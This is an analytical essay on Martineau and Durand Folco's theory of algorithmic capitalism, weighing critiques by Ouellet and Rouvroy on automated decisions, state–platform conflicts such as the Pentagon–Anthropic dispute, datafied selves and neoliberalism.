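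He also objects that most machine-learning systems are black boxes, whose developers can't necessarily explain a given result. Prisoners also face trade secrecy. Ensign and colleagues note that the details of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, are proprietary. This secrecy illustrates the shared interest of state and capital better than the black box does, since it protects the vendor's product and spares the authority from having to defend the formula. A legislature could end it by requiring disclosure, but that would not make a neural network easier to understand.

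Durand Folco extends the worry to bank loans, welfare benefits, university places and visas. In his view, people seem to remain involved in such decisions only to approve the software's output. An official might do so because checking every case would use up the time the software was supposed to save, and an official who overrules a warning will get the blame if something goes wrong.

Durand Folco's red lines would reserve high-impact or opaque decisions for humans, but he also suggests that automation may be acceptable where either the impact is small or the criteria are easy to explain. These rules conflict over a simple parole formula. The suggestion would allow it because it is easy to explain, but the red line would forbid it because it decides whether someone stays in prison. The red line fits the book's idea of domination better, because a prisoner who understands the formula still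 has no say in it.

Even the stricter rule would achieve little if officials could satisfy it by signing whatever the software recommended. They would need the time, information and authority to reject a recommendation, and the prisoner would need to be given reasons for the decision and a right of appeal. A parole board that almost never overruled its software would deserve suspicion, although the reason might be that the software gave good advice.

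### When companies and governments fall out

If state and capital share an interest, open conflict between them needs explaining. One such conflict is Meta's news block in Canada, which Durand Folco uses as an example. It began in August 2023, after the Online News Act required the largest platforms to bargain over payments to publishers. The block was still in force at the federal election of April 2025. Durand Folco concludes that Canadians are completely at the mercy of certain companies, even when their government tries to regulate those companies.

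The dispute counts heavily against fusion, since the government legislated against Meta's wishes and Meta retaliated. It counts much less against a shared interest, because the two sides were arguing over advertising money. The law did not require Meta to collect less data or give up control over what users see. A conflict of this kind can also end with more people sharing the interest than before. Google settled by agreeing to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, which gives Canadian publishers a stake in Google's continued success.

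The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a harder case that arose after the French book appeared. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

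In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

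This case also contradicts the idea that state and capital have fused. Their mutual dependence looks lopsided, since the Pentagon was willing to break with a supplier. Anthropic and the Pentagon shared an interest in the military using advanced AI, but much of their quarrel was about who would control it. Their interests diverged on mass surveillance, which Anthropic refused to help with and which is close to the centre of what Martineau and Durand Folco mean by algorithmic power.

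One could reply that "capital" means the whole class of firms, and that another supplier may accept the Pentagon's terms. That reply is fair if another supplier does accept them. But if nobody checks whether one has, no evidence could count against the claim, because some company will nearly always be willing to sell.

Better counterevidence would be a public authority that limits algorithmic power itself, including its own. The European ban on predicting crime from profiles alone does this in a small way, because it takes a tool from the police as well as a market from vendors. In another example, from Durand Folco's 2022 article, Barcelona adopted a policy of "technological sovereignty" to bring its digital infrastructure under democratic control and resist platforms such as Airbnb and Uber. So the common interest is at most a tendency, which voters and officials can sometimes reverse.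 Some of the reforms Durand Folco and Martineau propose, such as nationalising the telecommunications companies Bell and Vidéotron, depend on this because they would have to go through the state.

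## New forms of alienation, and whether neoliberal rule has ended

Whether citizens can reverse the growth of algorithmic power depends partly on how living with algorithms affects them. In the English edition, Martineau and Durand Folco end the title of thesis 16 with algorithms "shaping new subjectivities", meaning new ways of understanding oneself and answering for what one does. In thesis 17, they introduce "new forms of alienation".

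### Connected, isolated and dispossessed

Durand Folco and Martineau write in their English summary that data extraction and online socialising create new kinds of self. They see a tension between these "connected selves" and the alienation, isolation and dispossession that come with the technology. For example, a man who lives alone might post a photograph of his dinner and get forty likes within an hour. He is connected to other people, but he has still eaten alone, and the likes gave him no reason to ring anybody.

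Meanwhile two companies have recorded what he cooked, said and listened to. According to Durand Folco, they take such data without payment and mostly without consent, then sell it to advertisers. He cannot inspect his profile, but it is used to choose the recommendations and offers he receives. This is alienation in the Marxist sense, because he encounters his own activity as something other people own and direct.

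These claims need different kinds of support. Dispossession follows from how the companies do business, so it applies to every customer. Isolation is an empirical matter. Another man might use the same assistant to ring his sister every night, and only a comparison with similar people who don't use one could show which pattern is typical. Alienation is harder to assess because its meaning is unclear. Ouellet quotes page 98, where Martineau and Durand Folco call activity on social networks a form of work, sometimes painful and alienating, sometimes playful and pleasant. This seems to treat alienation as an unpleasant feeling. If it means loss of control instead, the man is alienated even if he enjoys his evening. Their theory depends on this second meaning, since a platform everyone hated would collect very little data.

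Martineau and Durand Folco also described a "fetishism of algorithms" in 2023. They adapted the idea from Marx, who argued that people in a market treat the value of goods as a natural property, although it comes from relations among the people who make and exchange them. In the kitchen, the assistant seems to know the man's taste. Its choice of song draws on what thousands of other listeners played and on the work of engineers, poorly paid data labellers, and the miners and factory workers who produced the device. He mistakes his relation to all these people for an ability of the machine. Martineau and Durand Folco call Amazon's assistant Alexa a double fetish, because its docile voice also makes the owner feel like the master while Amazon's systems surround him.

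Martineau and Durand Folco admit that the analogy with Marx's commodities does not hold at every point. It does help explain why people seldom object, because a talent does not seem like something to argue with. But seeing through the fetish does not give people control, and someone who has read the whole book and can name the countries where the minerals came from still cannot change what the assistant recommends.

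Ouellet reports that Martineau and Durand Folco claim on page 371 that a "datafied subject" has overtaken the neoliberal one. They associate neoliberalism with *homo economicus*, the individual who calculates his own advantage. Durand Folco told Berthier that algorithms influence even how people picture themselves. The man in the kitchen may gradually learn from the likes which of his dinners are worth photographing, and then which are worth cooking. He would be datafied in the sense that he knows himself partly through numbers a company sends back to him.

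### Getting people to act

Martineau seems to contradict the title of thesis 16, in which algorithms shape subjectivities. He told Berthier that the aim is to get people to do things, and denied that it is to shape subjectivities.

The contradiction is mostly a matter of definition. Martineau explains "shaping subjectivities" as wanting to tell people what to think, which is very narrow. Nobody has told the man what to think about his dinner, and he may not have changed a single opinion. He has still acquired the habit of seeing his food through other people's eyes. A power that only wants clicks can leave such habits behind. (Martineau's election example fits badly even with the narrow definition, because he says the messages about Hillary Clinton were meant to radicalise certain opinions.)

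Rouvroy changed position in a similar way. In 2013, she and Berns wrote that algorithmic governmentality produces no subjectivation, the process by which people become able to reflect on themselves and give an account of their acts. It works on fragments of data, without anyone having to explain who they are. In *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, Rouvroy (2016) still holds that meaningless flows of data make it possible to avoid subjectivation, but adds that this way of governing does "produce" quite particular subjectivities. She describes data as scattering the individual across many profiles, such as consumer, potential fraudster, and more or less reliable employee. No longer having to account for themselves, people become endlessly calculable, comparable and interchangeable.

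Both statements can be true. A child who is never asked for reasons will still grow up to be somebody, but probably somebody with less practice at giving them. Rouvroy similarly hypothesizes that surroundings which anticipate people's wishes deprive them of occasions to step back, desire and imagine, and so eventually of the ability to do so. She calls her essay a set of preliminary and uncertain intuitions, and it includes no study of actual people, but it is useful as a guide to what such a study should look for.

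One way to tell an intended aim from a side effect is to ask what the company would do if the effect disappeared. In Martineau's example, an insurer puts a sensor in the car. If every driver braked at stop signs but remained reckless in character, the insurer would lose nothing as long as the sensor stayed in place, so a change in the driver's character is a side effect. A social network, however, gets much of its data from people's wish to be seen by others. If that wish vanished, the company would have to revive it. The company is therefore shaping selves as a means to revenue, even if no manager ever wrote that down as a goal.

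Designers may notice that anxious users check their phones more often, and keep the feature that makes them anxious because it makes money. After that, it is hard to call the anxiety unintended. So Martineau's statement is right about his own example, the car, but much less convincing about the social networks where people form their self-image.

### Persons and parts of a machine

Rouvroy cites a distinction between "alienation" and "machinic enslavement" by Maurizio Lazzarato, an Italian sociologist and philosopher, to explain how a power can work without addressing anyone. Lazzarato uses "alienation" more narrowly than Martineau and Durand Folco do. For him, it works on whole persons through meaning. People recognise themselves in roles presented through words and images, such as mother, doctor or good customer. Machinic enslavement, in his account, works below the level of the person,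 through signals that need no interpretation. It uses feelings, perceptions and reflexes as parts of a larger machine, and it functions without addressing people or requiring them to believe anything.

Rouvroy borrows an example from the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. A driver daydreams on a familiar road, hands and feet still responding to the car and the traffic, until a signal brings back full attention. The driver is a component of the machine during the daydream and a person again afterwards. "Enslavement" is a technical term here, since the driver may be happy and has no master.

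Most of the examples that Martineau and Durand Folco give in their articles and interviews look like alienation in Lazzarato's sense. Drivers learn from their insurance score whether they are careful, and they can be proud of it or resent it. With its targets and penalties, Amazon treats people in its warehouses as workers who can succeed or fail. Warehouse work is also partly machinic if the pace becomes so automatic that workers reach from shelf to shelf without deciding to. The self-locking handbag and the car that will not start fit neither category, because they are ordinary physical obstacles, like a padlock.

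The endless feed is the clearest candidate for machinic enslavement. Durand Folco told Berthier that the big platforms use every tactic to keep people online as long as possible, and Martineau said that this form of power acts on desires and drives. Someone who scrolls for forty minutes while thinking about work closely resembles Guattari's driver.

The difference matters in practice because people can respond to a system that addresses them. A driver can dispute a score. Amazon employees, as Durand Folco notes, formed their first American union in April 2022, after two decades of struggle. Even machinic enslavement is intermittent in Guattari's example, since the driver wakes up. Rouvroy goes much further when she concludes that predictive profiling makes persons disappear, but a person whom profiling ignores still exists and may well object.

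### What a society loses

Ouellet complains that the book dwells on the individual's losses and neglects society's, starting with the charge that Martineau and Durand Folco share Zuboff's liberal individualism. That charge is overstated. Durand Folco told Berthier that a living democracy needs shared meanings and some social cohesion, and that personalised feeds can leave people in entirely different worlds of meaning. Still, he presents this largely as a decline in the quality of debate, with more insults, false news and echo chambers. Ouellet, by contrast, means that society loses its ability to decide what its debates are for and to turn them into institutions.

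The next premise comes from the sociologist Michel Freitag, and Ouellet (2021) sets it out at length in *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l’intelligence artificielle*. A society is more than a sum of individuals, because a common language and common norms guide how people act. Modern societies also built institutions, such as public debate and legislation, through which they could deliberately change their norms. Collective alienation is the loss of that capacity. Ouellet admits that this describes an ideal type, and that modern societies also sought technical control over nature and social life. The admission weakens the contrast with the present. Where most people could not vote, society as a whole was hardly setting its own ends, so later generations have lost less than the premise suggests.

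Ouellet argues, again following Freitag, that *power* is giving way to *control*. Power is the capacity to establish a general norm that guides people's conduct through law and politics, while control is the capacity to act on that conduct directly.

For example, when a parliament caps rents, it sets a norm that everyone can read, that tenants can invoke in court, and that the next parliament can repeal. Suppose landlords instead use software that sets each rent from what similar tenants have recently paid. Nobody then decides what a fair rent is, and people's responses to each figure become data for the next. Ouellet quotes the legal scholar Alain Supiot on this reversal, in which the norm comes from measuring the facts instead of standing above them. The tenants' own payments return to them as an impersonal force. Each tenant may have signed freely and even be satisfied with the flat, but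 tenants no longer decide together what a fair rent is, as they once could.

This is the most valuable part of Ouellet's critique, because it identifies a harm that no survey of contented users would detect. The claim that control is *replacing* power is weaker, because a parliament could ban the rent software, much as the European Union banned predicting crime from profiles alone. Direct control is also much older than computers. A speed bump slows drivers without persuading them of anything, and the town council can vote to remove it. The important question is whether some public body still has authority over the controls and can act before they change again.

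Rouvroy helps explain why the public might fail to use that authority. Older forms of profiling rely on categories people already know, such as ethnicity, so people whom the police single out can recognise one another and organise. Rouvroy argues that the newer profiles apply to one individual without placing that person in any collective context. Two tenants may pay more for the same hidden reason and never learn that they have this in common.

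This applies better to tenants and borrowers than to workers. Martineau and Durand Folco describe drivers and couriers who develop a collective identity by fighting for recognition as employees, although the platforms call them independent contractors. These workers know who they work for and can find one another. Borrowers a bank has rejected usually can't find one another unless a journalist or regulator publishes the pattern of rejections.

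Finally, Ouellet objects to the remedy that Martineau and Durand Folco propose in thesis 19, a critical ethics of virtue. Ouellet cites the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who thought that the fashion for ethics conceals a crisis of the shared meanings on which political action depends. Ouellet would rather they looked to each society's existing norms as a basis for institutions that could protect it. But Ouellet's closing appeal names no institutions, whereas Martineau and Durand Folco do propose some, including democratic economic planning.

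### Has neoliberalism ended?

Martineau and Durand Folco write that algorithmic capital is a new stage that built on neoliberalism and then superseded it. They see the decade of austerity after 2008 as a transition, with both ruptures and continuities. Ouellet replies that algorithmic rule as a whole, like the platform state, fulfils neoliberalism.

Martineau and Durand Folco disagree with Ouellet partly over what "neoliberalism" means. On page 199, which Ouellet quotes, they describe it as an economic doctrine consisting of free markets and free trade, privatisation, deregulation, criticism of the welfare state, and the fight against inflation. Borrowing a distinction from Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, Ouellet calls these the slogans meant for the masses and distinguishes them from the underlying social philosophy of Friedrich Hayek. Hayek conceived of the market as a mechanism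 for transmitting information and of individuals as processors that respond to it. A government could give up free trade and keep this view of human beings, so neoliberalism could be over as an economic doctrine while still flourishing in Ouellet's sense.

Much of neoliberalism persists, even if its rule has ended in the sense Durand Folco and Martineau mean. They include market libertarianism in the increasingly dominant ideology of algorithmic capitalism.

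But the disagreement is also one of substance, and Hayek's philosophy fits Ouellet's side of it poorly. Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, much of it tacit, and that attempts to plan a whole society would end in totalitarianism. A platform that records millions of journeys, then sets fares and assigns drivers centrally, is trying to do a good part of what he thought impossible. Ouellet cites Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and management theory, who took up the idea that people decide with limited information but concluded, against Hayek, that large corporations needed some central planning and that AI could do it. Ouellet also observes that platforms remain hierarchical, whatever they claim, because their algorithms do the coordinating.

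Algorithmic rule is thus consistent with Hayek's view of what people are, but not with his view of what anyone can know about them. Hayek might have replied that a company facing competitors is not a state planner, though that reply becomes weaker as the number of competitors falls.

Ouellet adds that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who developed a model of neural networks in the 1950s, took Hayek as one of his main inspirations. Hayek's influence on Rosenblatt does not show whether a bank that uses a neural network today governs its customers in a neoliberal way.

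Ouellet also doubts that the datafied subject is new, because neoliberals already defined the individual as an information processor. Yet the earlier article gives a good reason to think that something has changed. In it, Ouellet writes that neoliberal government works by getting people to internalise the market's numerical standards, and that digital technology has since automated it. A freelance translator who studies her ratings and works weekends to improve them has internalised a standard and manages herself as a small business. A loan applicant whom a bank scores on data she has never thought about cannot do the same, because she has no idea what would raise the score.

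In Rouvroy's view, algorithmic governmentality both radicalises capitalism and neoliberalism and serves as their "immune strategy". It radicalises them by removing the limits on competition. Profiles put everyone in competition with everyone else, down to tiny fragments of data, and no norm of merit, need or fairness sets a boundary. The loan applicant competes without trying to. Algorithmic governmentality also immunises capitalism and neoliberalism by filtering out whatever could cause a crisis or a change of direction: the world itself, which it replaces with data flows; life, with its untimely births and deaths; and subjects, who can hold back or imagine a different course.

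The first half of this argument explains how competition can intensify while the calculating competitor fades away, which Ouellet, Durand Folco and Martineau all find difficult to explain. The immunity is much less certain. The company that runs a model cannot escape exhaustion and death, even if the model leaves them out. Durand Folco and Martineau point out that algorithms need servers, cables, electricity and metals, any of which can run short. Rouvroy ends by calling for limits on algorithmic governmentality to keep the world habitable, which would be pointless if the immunity were complete.

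When Berthier asked whether the old critical tools were still enough, Durand Folco said that algorithmic capitalism integrates and surpasses neoliberal rationality, and is sometimes in tension with it. In his view, the critique of neoliberalism remains relevant in many places, but critics have to combine it with a critique of algorithmic governmentality, optimisation and surveillance.

Durand Folco argues that food delivery platforms such as Uber Eats depend on a labour market that four decades of neoliberalism have made precarious. This dependence makes it easier to defend the claim that algorithmic capitalism "builds on" neoliberalism than the claim that it "supersedes" it. But Ouellet's term "fulfilment" does not fully describe the courier's situation either, since the courier works under a central planner. Couriers lack sick pay and take orders from an opaque program, and neither an employment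 contract nor a more transparent program would solve both problems.
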